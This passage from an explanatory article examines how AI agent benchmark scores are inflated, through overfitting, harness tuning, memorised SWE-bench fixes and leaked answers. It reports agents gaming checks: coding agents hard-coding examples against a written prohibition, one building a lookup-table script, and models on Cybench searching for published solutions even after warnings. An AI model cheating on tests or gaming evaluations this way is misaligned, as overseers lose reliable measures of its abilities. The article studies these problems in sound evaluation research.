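The revised tasks probably did not cause the drop either, since many of the changes made the graders accept more correct solutions, which should raise scores. The model and the harness remain as possible causes. The computer-use-preview model may differ from the one that produced the launch score, and OpenAI had tested CUA with its own tips and with the dock moved to the right. Testing both models in both harnesses would separate the two causes.

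### Whether the lower scores show overfitting

Overfitting is one of several things that can make a second score lower than the first:

published score − new score = overfitting + harder tasks + stricter grading + weaker setup + chance

Any of these terms can be negative, as with the more lenient graders on OSWorld. In all three tests, several of them changed at once:

| | OSWorld rerun | Emergence WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
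|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's score | 38.1% | 87.0% on WebVoyager | 87.0% on WebVoyager |
| New score | 31.3% | 68.6% | 61.3% |
| Tasks | same set, revised | revised, easiest ones replaced | different tasks, more websites |
| Grader | revised scripts | people instead of GPT-4o | people instead of GPT-4o |
| Step limit | 50 instead of 200 | none stated | none stated |
| Model | computer-use-preview | Operator, version not stated | Operator, version not stated |
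| Date | July 2025 | probably spring 2025 | early 2025 |

(The date for Emergence WebVoyager is a guess from an example in the paper, whose dates the script would have produced on April 30, 2025. If the guess is right, both web studies tested Operator before OpenAI moved it to a model based on o3.)

The OSWorld rerun could remove only an advantage that came from OpenAI's harness, such as the tips or the position of the dock, so it can reveal only that kind of overfitting. A model that had learned OSWorld's tasks during training would keep most of its advantage, because the rerun used the same tasks.

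Online-Mind2Web is a better test because its tasks differ from WebVoyager's. Its tasks are also harder, so Operator's drop in score has to be compared with other agents' drops. Percentage-point drops are hard to compare between agents with different starting scores, so the last column below uses odds (successes divided by failures).

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Drop in points | Odds divided by |
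|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.0% | 29.0% | 27 | 3.1 |
| Naive search agent | 51% | 22% | 29 | 3.7 |
| Operator | 87.0% | 61.3% | 26 | 4.2 |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45 | 7.0 |
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 30.0% | 59 | 19 |

The search agent scored 29 points lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager, even though Xue and colleagues had no reason to tune it to WebVoyager. Operator's score fell by 26 points, although its odds of success fell by a slightly larger factor than the search agent's. Operator's lead over the search agent grew from 36 points on WebVoyager to 39 on Online-Mind2Web. If OpenAI had tuned CUA, the model behind Operator, heavily to WebVoyager, that lead should have shrunk.

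The comparison is rough. The search agent relies on shortcuts, and Online-Mind2Web has fewer of them, so the drop in its score may overstate how much harder the new tasks are for a capable agent. A competitor measured Claude's 56.0%, apparently on only 50 tasks. Still, these numbers give little reason to think that Operator was badly overfitted to WebVoyager. Operator's first place on Online-Mind2Web is weaker evidence against overfitting, because the best agent in a group can be overfitted too.

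Overfitting may be why Browser Use is the outlier, but Akkil and colleagues point out another possible reason. Its developers used an LLM judge and then checked by hand only the runs that the judge had not passed, so the check could only raise the score. An LLM judge cannot explain Agent-E's large drop, because people graded that agent's original runs on all 643 WebVoyager tasks. The 25-step limit may have hurt both agents on the longer tasks.

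### Online-Mind2Web scores in 2026

Newer agents score much higher on Online-Mind2Web, but the developers use different graders:

| System | Score | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | people |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | people |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own LLM judge |
| GPT-5.4, tested by OpenAI | 92.8% | not named |
| GPT-5.4 in Microsoft's Webwright | 86.7% | WebJudge |
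| Claude Opus 4.7 in Webwright | 84.7% | WebJudge |
| GPT-5.4 in Microsoft's Fara-1.5 project | 83% | WebJudge |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | 70.9% | not named |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | people |
| GPT-5.4 in Enhans ACT-2 | 57.3% | people |

GPT-5.4 appears four times, with scores from 57.3% to 92.8%. *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, reports the highest score, as well as the score for Atlas, OpenAI's browser. GPT-5.4 worked from screenshots alone, in a research environment that may differ slightly from the product. Müller complains that OpenAI didn't publish its judge, harness or results for individual tasks, so nobody else can check the number. His own company's 97% comes from a judge it built itself, but the company published its prompts, results and judgments.

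Microsoft's tests come closest to an outside check. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a command line and up to 100 steps to control a browser by writing code. They also built a conventional screenshot-based agent with the same model, which did worse than Webwright at every level of difficulty. The screenshot agent therefore scored below Webwright's 86.7%, while OpenAI reported 92.8% for the same model and the same kind of input. The harness or the grader could explain the difference.

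Webwright's own score has a weakness because the agent helped choose the evidence that WebJudge saw. WebJudge needs screenshots, which an agent that writes code does not produce automatically, so Lu and colleagues told the agent to save pictures of the critical points.

The 83% comes from *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were using GPT-5.4 to produce training examples for smaller models, not to get a higher score. They barred it from some shortcuts, such as composing complex web addresses to skip steps on a site, because the smaller models could not have copied them.

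*Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists human-graded scores from Careerflow, the company that now grades runs for the benchmark's official leaderboard. Developers run their own agents, send in the recordings and pay $3,500 for all 300 tasks. Only the grading is therefore independent, whereas Xue and colleagues both ran and graded Operator themselves. Careerflow's customers are paying for a result they hope to publish, though ACT-2's score of 57.3% suggests that the graders do not approve everything.

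Human and automatic scores can't be ranked together. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0% when people graded it, but *MolmoWeb* lists it at 57.3%, its score on the automatic leaderboard. The same table lists OpenAI's computer-use-preview at 58.3%, exactly the score WebJudge gave Operator in 2025, so the figure probably belongs to the Operator product rather than the API model.

Older models, at least, score far below the top of the table when run in a shared harness. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* lists 12 model configurations, ten of them run in two different harnesses, with scores between 18% and 42%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 42.3% in one harness and 32.0% in the other, both well below Operator's score from months earlier.

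The rise from 61.3% to over 97% under human grading is too large for the graders alone to explain, and today's agents are clearly much better at these 300 tasks. It is harder to tell how much better they are at other tasks, because these have been public since 2025. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the leaderboard, asks developers not to train on them but cannot enforce this. Developers had not yet had a chance to compete on Online-Mind2Web when Xue and colleagues tested Operator, but by 2026 they were advertising their scores on it.

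## How developers tune agents to public benchmarks

Anyone can download the tasks of OSWorld, WebArena, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. A developer can then write rules for particular tasks, put knowledge of the test websites into the prompt, try many configurations and keep the one that scores best, or train the model on environments that resemble the benchmark. These methods are listed from most to least direct, and gains from the less direct ones are generally more likely to carry over to other work.

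### Rules written for known tasks

In the extreme case, a harness replays recorded solutions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Its makers released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, presents this harness to show how little a score on public tasks can mean.

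Most real cases are only partly like this. The best known is STeP (also spelled SteP), an agent for WebArena. In *SteP*, Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) describe a library of 14 "policies", each a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask, such as searching a list of orders. They decided which policies to write by grouping WebArena's own requests according to the steps required. The policy for searching orders covers six kinds of request, or 30 tasks.

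During a run, the active policy can act on the page, call another policy, or finish and return its result to the policy that called it. For example, to find every commit a user has made to any code repository, one search policy goes through the list of repositories and calls a second policy to search each one.

Sodhi and colleagues count 170 kinds of request in WebArena, and the library covers at least 50 of them. Their agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, scored 33.5%, compared with 14.9% for the best earlier GPT-4 agent. The gains were largest on the shop and the Reddit copy, where the library covered the largest share of requests. Success on the Reddit copy rose from 11% to 59%.

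Some of this gain did not depend on knowing the tasks. Sodhi and colleagues also tested an agent with the same kind of instructions and examples put into a single prompt of up to 8,000 tokens (word fragments), and it scored 23%. Giving the model only the instructions it needed at each moment therefore added about ten points, and this technique could help an agent on any website. The remaining eight points or so came from the instructions themselves and perhaps from the newer model.

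By mid-2024 STeP was first on the WebArena leaderboard with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues examined how it achieved this score. Several tasks on WebArena's copy of Reddit require the agent to open a user's profile, and STeP's policy is to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This works until the site changes the format of its addresses. Small risks like this add up when an agent calls many policies in one task. If each call had a 1% chance of failing after a redesign, a task with 30 calls would fail about 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰).

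Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to score far lower on unfamiliar websites, where none of its policies would apply, but they did not test this. The earlier GPT-4 agent's score of 14.9% gives a rough idea of how STeP might do without those policies.

They also defended STeP's design because its developers wanted to build reusable policies for tasks known in advance, not to measure how well an agent copes with the web in general. Sodhi and colleagues list the hand-written policies as a limitation, because someone who knows each new domain has to identify its subtasks and write the prompts. The method carried over to new software, although the WebArena policies could not. When Sodhi and colleagues tried it on MiniWoB++, a set of 45 small web exercises, with worked examples from only six of them, the agent succeeded 96% of the time.

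The 35.8% score is therefore informative for a company that wants to automate a fixed set of jobs on its own website and is willing to write the policies. These policies should also work on new tasks of the same kind, such as opening another user's profile. Readers who treat the leaderboard as a ranking of general web agents misinterpret the score.

### Knowledge of the test sites in the prompt

A developer can also write notes about a website that aren't tied to particular tasks. OpenAI's website tips for CUA on WebArena were mostly of this kind. The score rises because the agent explores less and avoids traps the developer has already found. The notes should also help with any task on the same site that the developer never saw, but they should help on other sites only as far as those sites work the same way.

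ARC-AGI-3 provides an extreme example of tuning to a known task. In a test with Duke University that The Decoder reported, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-written harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with or without it. The high score shows that the model could read the screen and make the right moves once the people who wrote the harness had given it a strategy.

Two games are a small sample, and each game in ARC-AGI-3 is meant to be new to the player. Notes on websites probably transfer better than notes on these games because websites have more in common. For example, a note about the filters in one online shop will often help in another.

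### Choosing the best of many configurations

A developer can overfit an agent to a benchmark without reading any of its tasks, by running the benchmark after every change and keeping only the changes that raise the score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the development process adapts to the test suite each time a developer does this. Some of the changes kept this way are real improvements, but others raised the score by chance.

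The size of the luck is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a developer tests ten configurations that are all equally good. Each measured score has a standard error of 2.6 points, as for a score of 38.1% on 361 tasks, and the errors are independent. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be too high by about

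1.54 × 2.6 = 4.0 points

An agent with a true success rate of 38% would probably appear on a launch page with a score of about 42%. Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general effect for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own.

In practice the errors are correlated, because every configuration is tested on the same tasks. If the benchmark contains many easy tasks, all ten scores rise together and no configuration gains an advantage. When the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). In the earlier example, where the agent's score varied by only 1.1 points between reruns, r is about 0.82, which gives the 1.7-point excess already stated for ten useless settings.

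| Configurations tried | Excess in standard errors | Excess with independent errors | Excess with r = 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.3 points | 2.2 points |

The last column assumes that the configurations' scores differ only because of chance in each run. Real configurations also differ in which tasks they suit. A new prompt may happen to help with five of OSWorld's tasks and be no better on office work in general. Rerunning the benchmark would then produce the higher score again, and only new tasks would reveal that it was a coincidence. The excess for ten equally good configurations is therefore probably between 1.7 and 4 points.

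The effect is smaller when the configurations differ in quality. A clearly better configuration will usually win without luck, and its lead should carry over to new tasks if the improvement is general. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper changed the size of the effect in their simulations but confirmed that it shrinks as the true values of the options move apart.

Programs now do this search automatically. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes one that reads the records of an agent's runs and rewrites its harness. It raised success on Terminal-Bench 2 from 40% to 50%, compared with 47.5% for a harness that experts had tuned by hand. In a comparison of search methods, it reached 72.3% on its development tasks after about 1,000 runs, while two older programs stalled below 65% after about 2,800. Few human developers would try that many variations, so the risk of picking one that scores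 well by chance grows as these tools become more powerful.

### Training on environments that resemble the benchmark

Training on a copy of a benchmark's environment is the least direct of the four methods. A developer builds copies of websites or programs, has a strong model attempt tasks in them, and trains a smaller model on the successful runs. The smaller model then scores higher on the benchmark because it was trained on similar screens.

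Awadallah and colleagues tested this on WebVoyager. They built working replicas of four of its 15 websites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), with realistic data, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on runs in the replicas. On the real websites, this model completed 83.4% of the tasks, while a model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites completed 73.4%. The success rate rose on all four sites, with the largest gain on Hugging Face, from 59.5% to 73.0%.

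What the model learned in the replicas helped it on the real sites, despite their advertisements, delays and different layouts. But the trained model had also seen more data than the comparison model, so some of the gain could have come from extra practice of any kind. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model improved on other websites. A developer who built replicas of all 15 sites might add ten points to a WebVoyager score, and a reader would naturally take this as progress on the web as a whole.

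Developers who trained models without the benchmark's own software provide better evidence of broad transfer. *SoftwareGym* (2026) reports training a model in 182 invented applications from twelve categories. None was an OSWorld program, yet the model's success on OSWorld rose from 41.39% to 56.97%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. A model that improves on programs it never practised on will probably improve on other unfamiliar programs too. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) likewise reports substantial gains on eight outside benchmarks for two models trained only in synthetic environments. Overfitting to eight benchmarks is harder than overfitting to one, although developers can still use the outside scores to choose between training methods.

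The makers of ARC-AGI-3 take a stricter view. They count training on large numbers of similar games as "domain-specific overfitting", even if none of those games appears in the test, because they want to measure how well an AI system handles something new. Whether this kind of training makes a score misleading depends on what the score is meant to measure. Someone buying an office assistant, for example, has no reason to mind if it was trained on 182 office programs.

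### What a held-out set has to leave out

The same question determines how to build a held-out set. Kapoor and colleagues' count of suitable held-out sets breaks down as follows by their four levels of generality:

| Level | What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | one task under fixed conditions | more examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
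| Task-specific | one task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight after a redesign | examples under changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | any task in a domain, such as web browsing | whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | tasks in many domains | whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Five benchmarks had held-out tasks that were too similar to the public ones to support the intended claims. The counts depend partly on guesswork, because many benchmark designers had not said how general a skill they wanted to measure. WebArena, for example, could be either task-specific or domain-general, the two middle levels of generality. It had no hidden versions of its websites with changed layouts, which a task-specific benchmark would need, and no tasks on websites that developers had not seen, which a domain-general one would need.

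Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should be responsible for preventing shortcuts, because building one good held-out set is easier than inspecting every agent for them.

That was the position in 2024, but some newer benchmarks do better. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, for which its makers publish only overall scores. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page, the makers do not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress. The hidden games are new environments, which are needed to support a claim that an agent is domain-general.

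*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark with a private pool of tasks. Its designers ran one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on the full pool, and its success in each field of work correlated closely (0.89) with its success on the public tasks. This shows that the public tasks are a fair sample of the fields, but it can't rule out overfitting, because the correlation would be the same if an agent scored ten points too high on the public tasks in every field.

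Another solution is to generate new tasks on demand. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) does this for 41 families of electrical engineering problems, using a secret starting number. The three agents it tested did at least as well on the new cases as on the public ones, so there was no sign of overfitting. But the best agents scored nearly perfectly on both, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. The new cases also belong to the same 41 families, so they can't reveal overfitting to the families themselves.

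Even a private test set can fail to prevent overfitting if its tasks are too similar to the public ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that this has happened to two earlier ARC benchmarks, in which the player sees a few coloured grids and must work out the rule behind them. In one test, a model used the benchmark's colour code correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, which could help it on both the public and private puzzles because they follow the same pattern. It was unclear whether the developer had trained it on this material on purpose.

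If a benchmark is entirely public, a tester has to build the comparison set afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests three ways: repeating the original collection procedure and keeping the new tasks private, collecting recent tasks of the same type, or writing "twins" of the public tasks after the model's training cutoff.

### Measured gaps between tuned and unseen tasks

The widest gap comes from an experiment in which AI systems did the developers' work. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. In ten of its tasks, the coding agent received two example cases and a written description of what a customer wanted, such as an agent that translates scientific PDFs. It could submit up to ten drafts, and after each one it received a score and comments based on the examples. Wang and colleagues then tested the finished agent on six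 cases that the coding agent had not seen.

Five models were run on the ten tasks. In 11 of the 50 runs, the final product scored at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples. These 11 products averaged 9.9 points on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50, so a high score on the examples did not indicate a better product.

One of the 11, which was supposed to analyse databases, was close to a pure lookup table. It was a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. It searched each request for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for those examples. It failed all six unseen cases, five of them within about a hundredth of a second, because it did not recognise the type of request.

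The drop from 90 to 9.9 is not an estimate of how much AI labs inflate their scores. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose harder unseen cases, which covered parts of the customer's description missing from the examples. More than half of the unseen runs they could trace produced no valid result, mostly because the product stopped with an error, and some of those products were simply broken. Two examples are also far fewer than the hundreds of tasks in a typical agent benchmark.

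Five other tasks in the same study are closer to what a lab does. In each, the coding agent received a working agent for an existing benchmark and between 10 and 50 of the benchmark's tasks for tuning. The benchmarks were OSWorld, Terminal-Bench, BrowseComp (hard web searches), τ³ (customer service) and PinchBench (office work). The benchmark's own grader scored the agent on unseen tasks from the same pool. Over 25 runs, the average score rose by 13.1 points on the tuning tasks and by 1.8 points on the unseen ones. Based on the spread between runs, the standard error of the 1.8-point gain is about 2.6 points, so the true gain could well be zero.

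In one run on OSWorld, GPT-5.5 had ten tasks for tuning. Its third version scored 40% on them and later versions scored 20% and 30%, so the third became the final version. It solved one of 25 unseen tasks, while the original agent had solved three. With ten tasks and a success rate of 30%, the standard error is 14 percentage points, so which of a few versions scores highest is largely a matter of luck.

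Rules for known tasks did more damage. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and wrote separate instructions for the categories it had seen, although the written requirements prohibited hard-coding the examples. The agent gained 59.4 points on the tuning tasks and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

On four of the five benchmarks taken together, the tuned agents scored about 1.8 points lower on unseen tasks than the agents they started from. The exception was BrowseComp, where four of the five models improved the agent on unseen tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the agent's score from 18% to 46%. Its changes included accepting more forms of response and revising the general research instructions, which can help with any question. BrowseComp also had the largest tuning set, with 50 tasks.

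*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that in earlier studies of automatic harness tuning, the gains shrank markedly or even vanished on new tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a better result. Its developers tuned a harness with GPT-5.4 and moved it unchanged to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose 8.0 points on the tuning tasks and 3.4 on held-out ones. The published averages imply that the tuning tasks were only about a tenth of the total, so the 8.0-point gain is much less certain than the 3.4-point gain.

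Gains from tuning seem to transfer better to tasks that resemble the ones used for tuning. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 tuned a harness on three tasks about making computer systems faster. The improvement was largest on those three, smaller on other tasks of the same type, and not clearly present on unrelated research tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* addresses this problem by drawing each batch of tuning tasks from five different benchmarks, so that a change has to work for all of them, and by measuring progress only on held-out tasks.

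Training can leave a much smaller gap. *AgentHER* (2026) compares several ways of training a small model for WebArena. WebArena has no held-out set, so the researchers set aside 200 of its 812 tasks. Their best model scored 27.8% on all 812 tasks and 26.5% on the 200. The paper attributes the drop to overlap between training and test tasks, but the untrained model's score also fell, from 8.6% to 8.2%. Both models lost about a twentieth of their score, which suggests that the 200 tasks were slightly harder and that overfitting contributed almost nothing. However, the 200 tasks use the same websites as the rest, so the comparison can't show how the model would do on other sites.

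None of these experiments measured a lab's own tuning. A lab that tunes on all of OSWorld has far more tasks to learn from than the ten in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which should narrow the gap, but it can also run many more rounds of selection, which could widen it. Outsiders could estimate the net effect if labs published how many configurations they tried and a score on tasks they did not use to choose among them.

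## Leaked answers and agents that look them up

A score can also rise without any tuning because the answers are public. The model may have read them during training, or the agent may find them online during the test. Developers need a different defence in each case. They can filter the training data to keep the model from memorising the answers, and cut off internet access to keep the agent from looking them up.

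### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are old bugs in open-source Python projects, so the fix for each one is public on GitHub. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after having each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench reviewed by three engineers and removing the unclear or unfair ones. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and leaked answers in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

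The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138:

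- 49 had tests that insist on a detail the instruction leaves open. In one, the tests import a function called get_annotation, so an agent that fixes the bug with a function of another name fails.
- 26 had tests for something the instruction doesn't ask for. One task took its tests from a change that fixed three bugs, but the instruction describes only one of them.
- 7 had other faults.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no agent could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

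The faulty tests also helped expose the leak. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which is not in the instruction. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web framework it was repairing, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and could use up to 15 turns per task, changing its questions or writing the opening words of the other model's reply. Another model rated how much task-specific detail the replies revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

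All three models had memorized at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix to Django's login code from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a bug in an astronomy library, recalled the four lines the fix changed, and quoted the comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact fix and details of the task description from the task's ID alone.

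The GPT-5.2 example is the weakest of the three. Its fix is two short lines that follow almost directly from the hint, so a good programmer might have guessed them. Guessing doesn't explain the other two examples, because nobody guesses a comment word for word or a fix from an ID.

### How many points a remembered fix is worth

A model that can reproduce a fix from memory was almost certainly trained on it, though not necessarily through a copy of the benchmark. The repaired code is also in Django itself, so a developer who removed every SWE-bench file from the training data would still train on many of the answers.

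Reciting the fix also doesn't show that the model needed it. The number of points that memory adds to a score is

inflation = c × (p₁ − p₀)

where c is the share of tasks whose answers the model remembers, p₁ is its success rate on those tasks, and p₀ is the success rate it would have had on them without the memory. Recitation is evidence about c only. Suppose a model remembers 20% of the tasks and passes all of them. If they are easy and it would have passed 95% of them anyway, memory adds one point. If the tests demand names that nobody could guess, it adds 20.

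The 31 nearly impossible tasks are the best clue to how much memory raised GPT-5.2's score. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory added 6.2 points if the model relied on it to solve all of them. The true figure could be lower, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required names, or higher, because memory may also have helped on ordinary tasks.

OpenAI did not say how many tasks were contaminated or estimate how much this inflated scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI also did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so others can't recompute a score without the bad tasks. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the short programming exercises most and least similar to a model's training data. Those gaps probably overstate the effect of memorization,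 since exercises that appear often on the web may also be easier.

A model that fails to reproduce a fix from memory may still have an unfair advantage. For example, GPT-5.2 could not identify with certainty which version of Django introduced `edit_only`, but the name alone helped.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. The Decoder suggested a possible strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. OpenAI was slightly behind at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%. But OpenAI's evidence implicates its own model along with the others, and anyone can compare the published transcripts with the real fixes.

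OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later after a similar audit. Other labs kept reporting SWE-bench Verified. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic says in a footnote to its Claude Opus 4.7 release that its memorization checks flag some of the problems.

### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on six sets of medical questions. The study mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba that answers questions by searching the web. A language model then checked whether the pages the agent had opened revealed the answer.

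The agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions that many websites have copied. For the newer MedXpertQA, the figure was about 1%.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the inflation on MedMCQA. The agent got over 95% of the questions right when it had found the answer, and 84% when its searches had turned up suspicious web addresses but no page with the question or answer. If p₀ is 84%, the inflation is about 0.24 × 0.12, or 3 points, assuming that the leaked questions were no easier than the others. The researchers' highest estimate for any of their question sets is 4%. A leak can therefore affect a large share of a benchmark and still add only a few points if the agent would have answered most of the questions correctly anyway.

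Evaluators can't avoid the problem on BrowseComp by going offline, because the benchmark consists of hard web searches. Anthropic blocks web pages known to contain answers and searches the records of its runs for solutions that the agent reached in an unintended way. In March 2026 an improved version of this check found cases that the old one had missed, and Anthropic corrected its published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

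| System | New cases | What Anthropic did | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | blocked the leaks, reran the questions | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | blocked the leaks, reran the questions | 82.62% | 82.07% |

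In the reruns, Opus still got 8 of its 11 questions right, and Sonnet got 5 of 11. Between them, the agents could answer more than half of the questions without the leak, so marking all the tainted answers wrong would have lowered the scores too far. The corrections cover only the cases that the first check missed, so they don't show how much leaked answers would add to a BrowseComp score if nobody filtered them.

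### An audit of 22 models

Evaluators say an agent cheats when it takes a shortcut that the test was not meant to allow, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating on Cybench, a benchmark of puzzles from hacking competitions. Each puzzle contains a secret string that the agent has to find, and former competitors have published many of the solutions.

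Researchers at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 medium-difficulty puzzles, with one run per puzzle. The agents had web search tools and, at first, no instructions against looking up solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of every run, a program scanned for signs of cheating that Claude might have missed, and a person settled the cases still in doubt.

The agents passed 210 of 506 runs, a pass rate of 41.5%. Of those passes, 78 (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Excluding them leaves 132 passes, a genuine solve rate of 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated at least once, nearly always by searching the web.

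The 15-point difference overstates how much the agents gained by cheating. A pass counted as cheating if the agent had searched for a published solution, even if it found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle by itself. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the test with a short instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately, and the solve rate rose to 36.0% across the 21 models with valid runs. With a sterner warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate was 34.4% across all 22 models. So the models could solve about 35% of the puzzles without cheating, and cheating had probably inflated the original pass rate by 6 or 7 points. This estimate assumes the audit caught nearly all the cheating in the later runs.

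A few of the models show how much the choice of figure matters:

| Model | Passes with no rule | Of these, without cheating | Passes without cheating, after the short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 11 of its 19 passes. Once it had the instruction, it passed 20 puzzles without cheating, so it had been looking up solutions to puzzles that it could solve. The researchers estimate that two runs of one model may differ by up to four puzzles by chance, but the number of passes without cheating rose by 12, from 8 to 20.

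Instructions did not end the cheating. Under the sternest warning, eight models still had at least one pass with signs of it.

### Why earlier audits found so little

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported a cheating rate of only 0.3% on the same benchmark. They work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another audit that found 3.4%.

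Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The 37.1% and 3.4% are shares of successful runs, while CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs. The new audit found 78 cheated passes in 506 runs, or 15.4% of all runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

The difference in how cheating was defined explains more of the gap. CAISI counted a run only if the agent succeeded because it cheated, and the audit that reported 3.4% looked for confirmed downloads of solutions. The new audit counted any run with a suspicious search.

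Kouremetis and colleagues also suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may have discouraged cheating. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompts did not tell models to avoid looking up solutions.

The choice of models and tools probably matters more. CAISI searched old records it had collected for other purposes, many from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, which were among the newest models in the set. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through a command line or Python code, whereas Dreadnode's had tools made for searching. Only one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was in both audits, and neither audit found it looking up a solution. CAISI calls its figures lower bounds because its software may have missed some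 cases.

The rate also varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that agents had looked up the fix in 0.1% of runs and had passed the tests without a proper fix in another 0.2%. On its private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, the rate was 4.8%, because several tasks had loopholes that more than one model found. Kouremetis and colleagues report that the data company Datacurve flagged 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on SWE-bench Pro because the agent had got the fix from the project's own history. They also cite a 2026 UC Berkeley study showing that an agent could score highly on several well-known benchmarks without solving the tasks.

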